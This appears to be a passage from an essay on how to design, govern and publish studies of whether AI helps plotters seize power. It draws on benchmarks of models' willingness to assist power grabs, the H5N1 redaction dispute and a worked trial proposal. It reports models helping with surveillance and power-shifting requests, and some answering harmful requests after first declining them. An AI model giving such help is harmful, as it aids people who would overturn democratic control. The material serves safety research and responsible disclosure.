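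Including participants from different parties is not enough either. Bill Kristol, who played Trump in a 2020 exercise, is a conservative but also one of Trump's best-known critics. A Trump voter would have trusted the exercise more if someone who wanted Trump to win had played the part and agreed that the moves were fair.

Conservative exercises have drawn suspicion too. In 2020 the conservative Claremont Institute took part in a war game about a disputed election, and The Bulwark's *Notes on an Authoritarian Conspiracy* treated it as revealing the institute's ambitions. In 2024 the Heritage Foundation, also conservative, led an exercise that borrowed the Transition Integrity Project's name. The report, *Anticipating Election Disruptions to Ensure a Safe Transition of Presidential Power* (Ellwanger, Howell and DeVore, 2024), came out on 11 July, ten days before Biden withdrew from the race.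 According to the Associated Press' *The GOP group behind Project 2025 floats conspiracy theory* (2024), the report said that Biden was well placed to hold the White House by force, and his campaign replied that the report was meant to undermine faith in the election.

### Partisanship, normalization and practice

Moderate critics did not think the 2020 organizers were plotters. The Washington Examiner's *A new Electoral College coup* said the project was "not a nefarious cabal". A writer in The American Conservative thought that war-gaming the election could be valuable but that this attempt was clearly biased, partly because the report called Trump an authoritarian leader. Parts of the report support that criticism. Most of its recommendations were addressed to people resisting Trump, and it called for large progressive groups to anchor the protests.

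The organizers reasonably answered that Trump posed the greater threat and that treating both sides as equally dangerous would have been inaccurate. Events largely supported them. After losing in 2020, Trump claimed fraud, and his allies assembled alternative slates of electors. Researchers should therefore judge fairness by whether they would apply the same rules to either party, and accept that the findings may favour one of them.

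That defence is less useful for experiments with AI. The Transition Integrity Project studied one election with two known candidates, so it had to name them. The argument that AI could replace reluctant soldiers and officials applies to any head of government, so a team can test it without naming anyone.

Critics also say exercises make the unthinkable seem normal. Anton accused Democrats of planting the idea that Trump's removal would be Trump's own fault. Another writer in The American Mind compared the published findings to blackmail because they implied that only a big Biden victory would prevent violence. Nobody seems to have measured whether reading about a simulated coup makes people more willing to accept a real one. The 2020 report probably did not teach anyone about rival electors, which states had already used in 1876. The objection deserves more weight for a study of AI, which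 might reveal newer ideas.

Defenders reply that they need practice. The Transition Integrity Project argued that exhausted leaders would have to make important decisions quickly in a crisis, and would decide better if they had thought about the options beforehand. *Trump allies at Heritage declare 2024 election illegitimate in advance* points out that the project anticipated the fight over electors but not the deadly riot at the Capitol. The project reminded the journalist Alex Burns of "high-concept role play for political elites", as he wrote in a Politico article excerpted in Election Law Blog's *Alex Burns for Politico*.

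The practice argument supports tabletop exercises much better than uplift studies, because people in a tabletop exercise can play the officials who resist. In the trial of four-person covert organizations, every participant would practise attacking. The researchers could add teams that try to detect the organizations. Adding them would make the study more useful to defenders and its purpose easier to explain, but it would also cost more and expose more people to dangerous material.

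### Choices to make before the study starts

Setting the study in an invented country avoids accusing a real government, and it also helps keep plans from being reusable. A real setting can offend even an ally. In 1965 the Army dropped a planned Camelot study of French-Canadian separatism after the State Department warned that it would offend Canada. But officials may ignore results from an invented country. *Democracy on the Front Lines* (2024), from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, sets one of its scenarios in Lancaster County, which makes sense for an exercise about local election procedures. An uplift study seldom needs that much local detail.

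The team should give the plotter an office, such as head of government or chief executive, but no resemblance to a living person. If the scenario needs parties, the team can randomly assign the plotter to one party in half the sessions and to its rival in the other half. If participants behave differently depending on the plotter's party, the team will need more sessions to get a clear answer. Leaving out real politicians makes the study less vivid and less likely to attract attention from the people who should act on it.

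The choice of office can be political too. Forethought's argument depends on soldiers refusing unlawful orders, and refusal is a partisan issue in the United States. The American Mind's early 2026 essay *The Democrats’ Coup 2.0 Agenda Demands Accountability* accuses Democrats in Congress of attempting a coup because they urged troops to disobey such orders. It also reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, censured Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and began a review of his retirement rank. A retired officer asked to play a general who refuses the president should know about Kelly's case before agreeing.

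**Advance notice.** The team should send the same short description on the same day to officials from the governing party and the opposition. It should go to whoever would have to answer for the study in public, because notifying a department is not enough. The State Department had a representative on Project Camelot's planning group, but the ambassador in Chile still learned about the project from the newspapers. Advance notice gives officials a chance to leak the plan or press the host to cancel it, and one of them might be someone who would try to seize power. The description should cover the research question and the safeguards but not the tasks.

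Before recruiting, the team can publicly register the study's question, host, funders, dates and main measure. If a page of the study's materials leaks later, journalists can see from the entry that the study existed and what it was for. The entry will also alert thieves and hostile campaigners to the study, and it may tell participants more about the hypothesis than the researchers would like.

The team can keep the full protocol private and still prove that it existed on a certain date by publishing its *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the file. The code doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the file. This check requires the complete file, so the team should put the dangerous tasks in a separate document with its own code. An investigator could then check the rest of the protocol without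 seeing those tasks.

A report that appears during an election campaign will look like part of it. In the United States, a team that finishes its study in the first half of 2027 could publish more than a year before the 2028 presidential election. If a team waits until after an election, its warning may come too late. If it finds an urgent weakness just before an election, it should tell officials of both parties privately and publish the general findings afterwards.

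In case the study leaks, the team should write one page that explains who is paying, why the study exists, what participants do and who approved it. The sponsor, the recruiters and the researchers should all use this page so that they don't contradict each other, as Nutini's story and the Army's task statement did. Every sheet of study material should carry the study's name and the words "fictional exercise". However, a forger can remove these labels, and they will remind participants that they are pretending, which may make the participants behave less like plotters.

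One person should speak for the study, and the organizers should agree not to joke about their critics or argue with them online. Participants must remain free to talk about their experience, including in partisan terms, but the team can ask them to distinguish their own opinions from the study's findings. The team should also set aside money for participants' security before any names become public. If there is a leak, it should publish the page within hours, correct specific errors and offer an investigator from each party a supervised look at the protocol. It shouldn't release participants' plans to prove its innocence, even under heavy pressure.

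## Deciding what to publish and who may see it

A team that refuses to release participants' plans under pressure must still decide what to publish voluntarily. Publishing everything would let any plotter read the plans, but publishing nothing would limit the study's influence to people the team has told privately. Researchers who test AI models with requests about power face an easier choice because their files contain no plans by former military officers, yet they have made very different decisions about what to publish.

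### What four studies released

PowerBench, which Martorell and colleagues posted in October 2026, tests 24 models with 576 requests to shift power. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 per cent of requests to make someone else lose power, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone. The last figure is an average across targets ranging from individuals to whole societies.

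According to the ethics statement, the requests leave out explicitly illegal means and state no method, so they are not instructions for harming anyone. Martorell and colleagues will release all of them with the final version of the paper. They will release only 60 of the 495,936 answers, the ones that people labelled to check the automated judge. They acknowledge that users could use the results to choose the framing most likely to get help, since the paper shows which languages, nationalities and kinds of user the models refuse less often. They decided to publish anyway because developers need to measure these biases to correct them.

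That is a good reason to tell developers, but they could have been told privately. A better reason to publish is that developers are more likely to act when customers and journalists can see the results. PowerBench covers 16 developers in the United States and China, and some of them would probably have ignored a private report.

The release will also include the judge's verdict on every answer, so anyone can look up which models helped with which requests. This saves a plotter very little effort, because the requests are mild and anyone can send them to the models. Researchers running a power-grab trial should not publish such verdicts, because much of the usefulness of stolen plans comes from knowing which attempts succeeded.

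Hall took the opposite approach with the Dictatorship Eval, which has prompts at six levels of difficulty, and put every prompt and response online so that other researchers could build on the work. Hall's post has no ethics statement. Readers can see which ways of asking got far more help than others, but they can also check the scoring, which both studies left to AI judges, by reading the answer behind any score they doubt. PowerBench's readers will be able to check only 60 answers, all in English. The judge agreed with the majority of human labellers on 88 per cent of these.

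In *SocialHarmBench*, Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) published their code and 585 prompts on subjects such as censorship, election interference and war crimes. In their ethics statement, they list four principles, which are proportionality, educational value, transparency and responsible disclosure. They also say that the prompts describe documented events or plausible scenarios and are solely for safety evaluation, but they don't explain how the principles affected what they released. In computer security, responsible disclosure usually means warning a product's maker before telling the public. A warning would have limited value for the open-weight models in the study, because a developer cannot retrain copies already downloaded.

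The most awkward case is *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, an October 2026 case study by Hussain and Nicholas Vincent. They sent 110 surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT and got substantive guidance 66 per cent of the time. They summarize some of the harmful output for safety and offer the complete responses on request, without saying who qualifies. But they also print excerpts that they chose for being among the most operationally specific.

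Hussain argues that much of the material is probably already available in manuals and forums, and that a chatbot adds the ability to gather it, adapt it to a situation and answer follow-up questions. This account of the danger is plausible, though the study did not compare ChatGPT with a web search. It is also a reason not to print the excerpts, because picking out the most specific passages from 110 answers does some of the gathering for the reader.

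| Study | Prompts | Models' answers | Stated reason or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martorell and colleagues | All, with the final paper | 60 released, the rest withheld | Developers cannot correct what they do not measure |
| Hall | All online | All online | Others can build on the work |
| Pandey and colleagues | All online | Samples in the paper | Four general principles |
| Hussain | Examples in the paper | Excerpts and summaries, the rest on request | Summaries limit harmful detail |

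Withholding models' answers to a benchmark protects less than it seems to, because anyone with the prompts can ask the same models again. Withholding the answers is more useful once developers have fixed or withdrawn those models. In a trial with human participants, nobody can recreate what a team of former officials wrote by resending the task, so withholding their work and the judges' corrections protects much more.

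Public prompts create another problem, because AI developers train new models on text from the internet. A model trained on a benchmark's requests may learn to refuse those requests and look safer than it is. Martorell and colleagues will therefore put a *canary string* in their datasets. This is a distinctive sequence of characters that developers can search for in their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the file.

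Canary strings work only if developers look for them and remove the marked files from their training data. An excerpt copied into a news story will not contain the string, and the string does not stop a person from reading the file. But adding one takes little effort, so a team simulating power grabs should put one in every file, including those it never intends to publish. If each authorized reader's copy has a different string, the team may also be able to tell whose copy leaked.

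### Whether publication helps plotters or defenders more

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language model because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why those arguments may not apply to AI. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. For instance, criminals who cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive an employee by telephone exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no patch can remove and few people would want to give up.

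Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. The attackers who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. A student who reads about a successful coup simulation can't use it without soldiers to command. The head of a powerful state may have intelligence services and AI laboratories that could work out the same thing without the publication. Publication would probably most help someone between these two, such as a general in a smaller country who has troops but no AI specialists.

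Defenders also gain most from a finding they could not have made themselves. The defenders against a power grab include judges, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens. Hardly any of them can run an AI evaluation, so a published study could teach them a great deal. In computer security, researchers often warn a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. That practice would work badly here because AI developers and governments are themselves possible plotters. If only they received the finding, it might help someone plan a power grab without informing anyone who would resist it.

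Warning soldiers publicly rather than privately also makes it easier for them to refuse orders together in a coup, because each acts on what they expect the others to do. A hundred officers who each receive a confidential warning that AI could help a president bypass them may still expect one another to obey. If they all read the warning in a newspaper instead, each knows that the others have read it too.

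However, defenders have to be able to act on what they learn. An AI company might start reviewing its logs within weeks, whereas a legislature could take years to change how an army buys its software. If the only defence takes two years, publishing the details immediately gives plotters a two-year head start. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that attackers can turn defensive knowledge to their own use. The team should therefore publish only defences that still work after a plotter has read about them. For example, it should publish a rule that two people from different institutions must approve certain military commands, but not a list of the warning signs that log reviewers look for.

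Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common defence that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Their rule suits power-grab studies because small releases can add up to a larger risk. They say their framework covers only the security effects of publication and leaves out benefits such as holding AI laboratories to account. For power grabs, those benefits are hard to separate from security because public accountability is one of the main defences.

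### The danger of a striking headline

A headline reporting high uplift from AI could persuade someone that a coup is worth attempting, even if the study's details are withheld. A better study may make the headline more persuasive.

The general idea is no longer secret because Forethought published its argument in 2025. A trial adds confidence, which matters a great deal to someone who would face prison or death if the attempt failed. Defenders also need that confidence to justify expensive precautions. Even if the team withheld the results, its members, the host and anyone who received the private reports would still know them.

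How researchers report a finding can change whether publishing it does more good than harm. Suppose the trial of four-person covert organizations finds that teams with AI went undiscovered more than twice as long as teams without it, but lost this advantage once someone reviewed the AI's logs across conversations. The researchers could publish both findings together, after the company has started its reviews. They could leave out which tasks the AI did best, because those details would help a plotter decide where to use it and would not change what the company should do.

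This only works if there is a defence. If a trial found very high uplift and no precaution could be ready soon, the team would have a good case for delaying publication of the headline result while it told several branches of government. It should set a limit on the delay in advance, because a defence could take years and an open-ended delay would suit anyone who wanted the finding suppressed.

### The bird flu papers

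The best-known attempt to publish a warning without the dangerous details concerned the H5N1 bird flu experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that in September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that the virus could be made to spread among ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

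The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside advisers, to review both papers. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal authority to change them. In late 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The editors agreed to consider this only if flu researchers and health officials could get the full details some other way, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The government began looking for a secure way to provide them.

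Support for redaction then weakened. After a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. When the board met again at the end of March, the government still had no system for sharing the details. The board reviewed revised versions of the papers, heard new evidence and a classified briefing, and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

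NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that secrecy might damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper was immediately useful for misuse, while its public health benefits were unlikely to arrive soon. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a blunter explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, and no agency wanted the job.

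Nobody published a redacted paper, so the dispute cannot show whether readers would have filled in the gaps, though it is often cited as proof that redaction fails. It does show that redaction requires a working way to get the removed details to researchers who need them, and that the few months between submission and publication may be too short to set one up. Redaction would also have come too late to hide the main result, which Fouchier had already announced in Malta.

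A team that simulates power grabs should therefore decide who may receive withheld material before it has any. Choosing recipients will be harder than it was for bird flu research. Flu specialists mostly know who the other specialists are, and a health ministry can confirm their expertise. The people who need to know about a possible coup include opposition politicians and investigative reporters, and a government that vetted them could exclude its critics.

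In its November 2012 report, NSABB proposed four signs that a flu study might need special handling: the possible harm is substantial, it could happen soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would require little extra information or skill. These signs apply fairly well to simulated power grabs. A complete, expert-corrected coup plan could meet all four if the reader already commands soldiers. A statement that AI doubled the time before a plot was discovered does not meet the last one, since the reader would still have to work out everything else. The board also explained that special handling could mean changing a communication's content, timing or distribution, so researchers have more options than publishing or withholding a paper.

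### What readers can judge from a redacted report

Readers of a redacted report need a way to tell whether the study was careful. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a standard for how AI companies report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities, with 28 criteria developed with advice from 23 outside experts. A report should explain, among other things, which threat a test concerns, how graders scored it, which safeguards were active, how people performed on the same task, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. For each criterion, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing.

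The standard measures how well a company describes its tests, not how good the tests are. A company could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test, though readers could then see that it was poor. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks and caution that it is not sufficient for uplift studies.

Their treatment of secrets is the most useful part for research on power grabs. A report must include at least one sample question and answer, but the company can black out the dangerous parts. Their example, about altering a pathogen, has the pathogen, the alteration and the procedure blacked out, but readers can still see what the model was asked to cover, roughly how long the missing passages are, and that the question was of about average difficulty. If a company has to leave something out entirely, it can show the material to an independent body and include that body's statement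 in the report.

A redacted report on the covert-organization trial could give the number of teams, how the researchers recruited them, which model they used and how long each team went undiscovered. It could also include how often the judges agreed and which thresholds the researchers had set in advance. A statistician could then judge whether the comparison was fair and whether the numbers supported the conclusion. Readers would still need to see the tasks and plans to judge whether the tasks resembled a real conspiracy, or whether the experts were right to call a plan workable.

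Someone independent therefore has to read a sample of the withheld material. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a government AI institute, which would be a poor choice for a study of coups by the head of government. A legislative auditor could do it instead, with help from a former official who had no part in the study. The auditor should write a statement that describes what they read, says whether the withheld material supports the published conclusion, and records any disagreement. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting the research team alone.

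### Who sees what, and when

The team can decide layer by layer how much to publish. In the invented full-plan example, the study had an expected benefit of 20 units, and misuse would add 1,000 units of harm. Suppose private warnings provide 4 of the 20 units and publication can provide the other 16. The table shows what happens as the team publishes more.

| Published | Benefit from publication | Added chance of misuse | Expected harm | Value |
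|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline only | 10 | 0.1% | 1 | 9 |
| Headline and method | 14 | 0.3% | 3 | 11 |
| Also the prompts | 15 | 0.6% | 6 | 9 |
| Also the transcripts and plans | 16 | 3% | 30 | −14 |

A team that considered only full publication and silence would choose silence and lose the 11 units it could have gained by publishing the headline and the method. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is likely to be common, because most of what a legislator or journalist needs is in the first few pages and most of what a plotter needs is in the files. This is the case for tiered disclosure, which might look like this for a component or full-plan study:

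| Material | Who may see it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Everyone | 30 days after officials from several branches and parties receive it |
| Method | Everyone, without the text of the tasks; the independent auditor sees the full protocol | With the headline |
| Prompts | Everyone, for harmless proxy tasks; vetted researchers and the developer's safeguards staff, for parts of a power grab | Harmless ones with the headline; others once the dual-use panel approves each reader |
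| Transcripts | Vetted researchers, on the team's own machines and one component at a time | After the team removes identifying details, until the deletion date |
| Plans | The judges and the auditor, one component each | Until a second group of judges has rescored a sample, then nobody |

The 30 days give a company time to respond. A researcher told Shevlane and Dafoe that software disclosures are often delayed by only about a month. A longer delay would be risky here, because a plotter among the officials would know about the weakness while the public did not. If the finding leaks, or if an official tries to stop publication, the team should publish the headline at once.

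The developer's safeguards staff may need the prompts to improve the model's refusals, but they do not need to see participants' plans. If the study concerns the developer's own leaders, the team should also withhold the prompts from the company until an outside auditor has tested the model. Otherwise the company could train the model to refuse those particular prompts and announce that it had solved the problem.

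The tier for vetted researchers should stay small. If each reader had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a file, the chance of a leak would be about 10 per cent with ten readers and about 39 per cent with fifty. Written criteria for admission would be clearer than "available on request". The panel could ask what an applicant wants to find out, whether a less sensitive file would be enough, and whether the applicant works for anyone who might use the plan.

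The panel should reserve places for researchers in countries where coups are common. NSABB's majority worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect them. Sharing the details of a power-grab study only with experts in Washington and London would invite the same complaint. Researchers in coup-prone countries may also face more pressure from their governments to hand over what they know, so they should be able to read the files on the team's machines without keeping a copy.

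### Results that reassure

The same tiers should apply even when a team finds no uplift. A failed plan can still contain a useful component, and the scoring guide is as dangerous as it would have been after a success.

The greater risk is that readers conclude too much. Suppose ten teams with AI try to complete a covert operation and none succeeds. The highest true success rate that is reasonably consistent with this result is

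$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Here n is the number of teams, and p_max is the success rate at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes. With ten teams, p_max is about 26 per cent. With 30 teams it is about 10 per cent, and with 100 it is about 3 per cent. A finding that no team succeeded doesn't prove safety, because after ten attempts the real chance of success could still be one in four, which many plotters would accept. The researchers should print p_max beside the result.

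The model may also be more capable than it looked. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies sometimes report only tests of models with safeguards switched on, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone got round the safeguards. Scoring methods can also miss harmful responses. Hussain found a few responses in which ChatGPT declined a request and then supplied potentially harmful code. Two widely used automated classifiers gave those responses low scores for harm, and a study that counted only refusals would have recorded them as safe.

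The best protection is to decide before the trial what a low score would prove. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which a score below 60 per cent on an easy test would be strong evidence that a model lacked a dangerous skill, while a higher score would only justify more testing. A power-grab team could similarly announce that failure on the festival-planning task would count strongly against the danger, because running a conspiracy is harder than running a festival. Failure on the full plan would count for less, since the artificial setting or a lack of time might have caused it.

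Publishing only the reassuring results would be worse than publishing none. If five of ten trials had alarming results and the hosts suppressed those, the public would see only the five reassuring ones. Once people noticed the policy, it would also stop keeping the alarming results secret, because people would infer them from any registered trial with no published result. Researchers should therefore promise to publish the headline result of every trial, whatever it is, in the same format and after the same delay.

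### Results that embarrass the sponsor

Some findings are unwelcome to the sponsor without being dangerous to publish. A trial might show that the sponsor's model helps plotters more than competitors' models do, or that former officials of the sponsoring ministry mostly went along with unlawful orders. The sponsor can ask the team to remove such a finding "for security reasons", and outsiders may be unable to tell whether that is the real reason.

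McCaslin and colleagues give examples of companies concealing unwelcome evidence, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years before it left the market. Outsiders could eventually check car exhausts and patients' records without the companies' help. But in a power-grab study, the only evidence may be in files that the team has good reason to lock away and later destroy, so outsiders might never discover a cover-up.

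The team can make the excuse harder to use by asking the sponsor to justify each deletion on grounds the contract allows. The independent auditor should compare the text before and after the deletions and consider whether the sponsor would have wanted the same passage removed if it had concerned a rival. The team should state in the published version how many deletions the sponsor requested and how many the auditor rejected.

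Whether to name the model is a difficult decision. Naming it creates a hazard, because a published ranking would show a plotter which model helps most. But customers and regulators cannot put pressure on an unnamed company, and if the result is anonymous, every developer can claim that the problem is in someone else's model. It would be reasonable to withhold the name during the 30-day notice period and then publish it, even if the developer has done nothing. For an open-weight model that nobody can fix, a longer delay would achieve little, unless the trial had uncovered a weakness that few people knew about.

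Independent researchers may also get results they would rather not publish. A non-profit that raised money by warning about AI-enabled coups would be embarrassed to find that AI hardly helped, and might call the result "inconclusive" or describe only its most successful team. STREAM's criteria include reporting average results as well as the best ones, a measure of uncertainty, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. The auditor should apply those criteria to the non-profit as strictly as it would to an AI company.

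## A proposed trial reviewed from start to finish

Suppose an AI developer sends a reviewer the following proposal. Teams of four will spend five days running a covert organization with hundreds of members in an invented state, for a head of government who plans to stay in power illegally. Half the teams will have the developer's newest model, and the other half only a search engine and ordinary software. Each team will schedule the members' work, manage the money and keep people informed. Judges will then decide whether the organization could have lasted a year undiscovered. The developer wants to host the trial itself and has promised to start reviewing its logs across conversations if AI at least doubles the share of teams that succeed.

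The proposal specifies a decision, a decision-maker and a result that would change the decision, so it is better than many. The reviewer next asks how many people would have to take part.

### How many people it takes

The developer guesses that 20 per cent of teams will succeed without AI. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of teams needed in each group is

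$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the standard values for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection. For a rise from 20 to 40 per cent, n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 78.4, so the trial needs 79 teams in each group, or 632 people in total. For a rise to 60 per cent, the bottom of the fraction is 0.16 and n is 19.6, so the trial needs 20 teams in each group, or 160 people in total. *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, uses a slightly different formula that gives 82 teams instead of 79, so the last digit is not exact.

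The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, about a quarter as many as this proposal. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With the stricter 0.005 threshold from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the developer would need 134 teams in each group, or 1,072 people in total.

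The total is so large because teammates share ideas, which means the researchers have to count each team as a single result. Using teams makes the trial more realistic, but four people practise conspiring for every result. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out, nearly a fifth of teams will lose somebody. To finish with 79 complete teams in each group, the developer would have to recruit 97 per group, or 776 people in all.

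If AI raises the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, the smaller trial, with 20 teams in each group, would have only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting the increase. By running it, the developer would probably train 160 people in conspiracy without learning whether to review its logs.

The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, shows how little a very small trial can establish. On their first attempt, one of five participants without AI completed the procedure, compared with three of five with AI. The developer would hope to see these same rates, 20 and 60 per cent. But if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time. The pilot's size was reasonable because it used a harmless task and was meant to find out how to run such studies, but a power-grab trial of that size would be much harder to justify.

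*Current sample size conventions* (Bacchetti, 2010) disputes the idea that a trial with less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect is inadequate. Each additional participant adds less information than the one before, so a trial half the size keeps more than half of the expected value. Bacchetti argues that large trials are the most likely to burden people for too little return. This is a good argument against treating 632 participants as a minimum, but a weaker defence of a tiny trial on power grabs, because some of the danger comes from the scenario and scoring guide, which would be much the same for ten teams as for 158.

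The 20 per cent figure is also a guess. If only 5 per cent of teams succeeded without AI, detecting a doubling would take 432 teams in each group, or 3,456 people. The reviewer therefore asks for a pilot with harmless tasks, such as organizing the imaginary festival. The researchers can adjust the time limit until about a fifth of people succeed without AI, though the real tasks may still be harder or easier. The reviewer also wants most participants signed up before the first session, because the trial could otherwise expose hundreds of people and still be too small. According to *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*, only about half of trials reach their recruitment target.

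### The reviewer's decisions

The reviewer sends back the full-plan version. At success rates of 20 and 40 per cent, the trial would produce about 47 plans that judges considered workable. The developer doesn't need any of them to decide whether to review its logs.

The reviewer accepts the researchers' revised version. Scheduling, finance and communication are now separate tasks, each set in a different invented state, and each participant works alone on one of them. The trial needs 79 people in each group instead of 79 teams. With 27 people per task in each group, the total is 162, or 174 with the same allowance for dropouts. The developer agrees to act if AI doubles the share of people who complete their task, whichever task it is.

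This version can't show whether four people would work well together. It also can't reliably show which task AI helps with most, because with 27 people in each group, the margin of error for a single task is about 24 percentage points either way. The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing a procedure into segments to find out where people fail and how AI helps them. In a power-grab trial, that information would also be useful to a plotter, so the reviewer accepts leaving the question unanswered.

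Next, the reviewer moves the trial to a university and arranges for the legislature's auditor to receive the results, because the developer's leaders could misuse the material. The developer still supplies the model, but a fixed copy runs on the university's machines because an update halfway through the trial could spoil the comparison. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one researcher who had seen a model start refusing more requests after an update.

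The reviewer also requires approval from a dual-use panel, because the university's ethics board is not supposed to consider how others might eventually use the findings.

The reviewer draws on a televised experiment for the stopping rules. In December 2001 the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam divided volunteers into guards and prisoners in a mock prison built for the BBC. Their model, the Stanford prison experiment, had been planned for two weeks but ended after six days because of its effects on participants. McDermott (2019) recalls that an independent ethics panel was proposed for the BBC study because the plans did not clearly separate leading the research from running the prison.

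*BBC Television ‘The Experiment’* (McDermott, Öpik and colleagues, 2002) describes how the panel worked. Its contract allowed any three of its five members to end the study, provided two of them were on site. A member made an unannounced visit every day and could watch the previous 48 hours of recordings. If something looked wrong, the member first asked the producer to fix it. If still not satisfied, the member consulted a clinical psychologist and at least two colleagues, who could agree to warn or remove a participant.

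The panel never had to use its formal powers, so nobody knows whether the BBC would have accepted an order to stop. The BBC had chosen the panel's members, and one was its own employee. The reviewer copies the contract and the surprise visits but has the university's ethics board choose the members. The new panel may stop the trial for any reason listed in the trial's written rules, and the one person who can halt it immediately keeps that power.

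Finally, before any data are collected, the reviewer has everyone sign the table of who may see what, because once there are results, each party will know which ones a change to the table would hide. The table rules out the full sharing of materials that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends, and the researchers should disclose this in the trial's report.

### Three possible results

Bacchetti recommends planning a study around the estimates it might produce and how uncertain they would be. Suppose 81 people in each group finish the trial, and 16 of those without AI complete their task. The last column of the table gives the range of true differences reasonably consistent with each result.

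| Result | Completed with AI | Difference from the group without AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 16 of 81 | 0 points | −12 to 12 points |
| Moderate effect | 32 of 81 | 20 points | 6 to 33 points |
| Large effect | 49 of 81 | 41 points | 27 to 54 points |

Whatever the result, the lead researchers, the auditor and the developer's head of safeguards learn it on the same day, and officials from the governing party and the opposition receive a short summary that day. The university publishes the headline result 30 days later. Participants hear it the day before publication, so that they don't first read about it in the news.

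If the trial finds no effect, the developer doesn't have to start the reviews, because the interval makes a doubling unlikely. Before announcing this result, the researchers check whether anyone in the group without AI used a chatbot at home, which could have hidden a real effect. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest letting participants admit to this without penalty, so that the researchers can exclude their data.

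The public summary gives the interval and names the model and the three tasks. McCaslin and colleagues likewise want reports to be clear about what an uplift experiment was large enough to show. This trial cannot rule out a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, and it didn't test persuasion or surveillance, so its results don't cover them. The 30-day wait also applies to reassuring results.

The result will soon be out of date. A co-author of the Hong trial, writing for METR, recommends running trials about every six months to keep up with new models. This trial would then need more than 300 new participants a year. It would be safer to repeat the harmless pilot with each new model and return to the real tasks only if people with AI do much better than before.

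**Moderate effect.** AI has exactly doubled the number of people who complete their task, so the developer starts its reviews during the 30 days. It may point out that the true difference could be as small as 6 points, but it promised to act on the estimate. If one fewer person with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.94 and the developer would not have had to act. The public summary gives the ratio whether or not the developer has to act, so readers can judge a near miss.

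The METR essay argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. If the developer waits for the result before hiring anyone to build the review system, 30 days will not be enough. The developer shouldn't need a new policy, though. Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic, for one, already prohibits helping with illegitimate concentrations of power, so a company with a similar rule would only have to enforce it better.

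The officials' summary recommends reviewing logs across conversations and leaves out the results for each task. The auditor can see those results but is told how unreliable they are.

If the effect is large, with three times as many people succeeding with AI as without it, the developer starts the reviews at once, and the auditor briefs senior legislators from both parties in person on the day the result comes in. During the 30 days, the university also shares the headline result with other leading developers, whose models can probably do much the same. Log reviews can't detect someone running a downloaded model on a private computer, so legislators need to know that the developer's action solves only part of the problem.

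Under the disclosure table, the dual-use panel can delay publication once, for up to 60 more days, if no useful defence is ready after 30 days. Participants don't learn which methods worked, and the team deletes the participants' work on schedule even though it has become more interesting.

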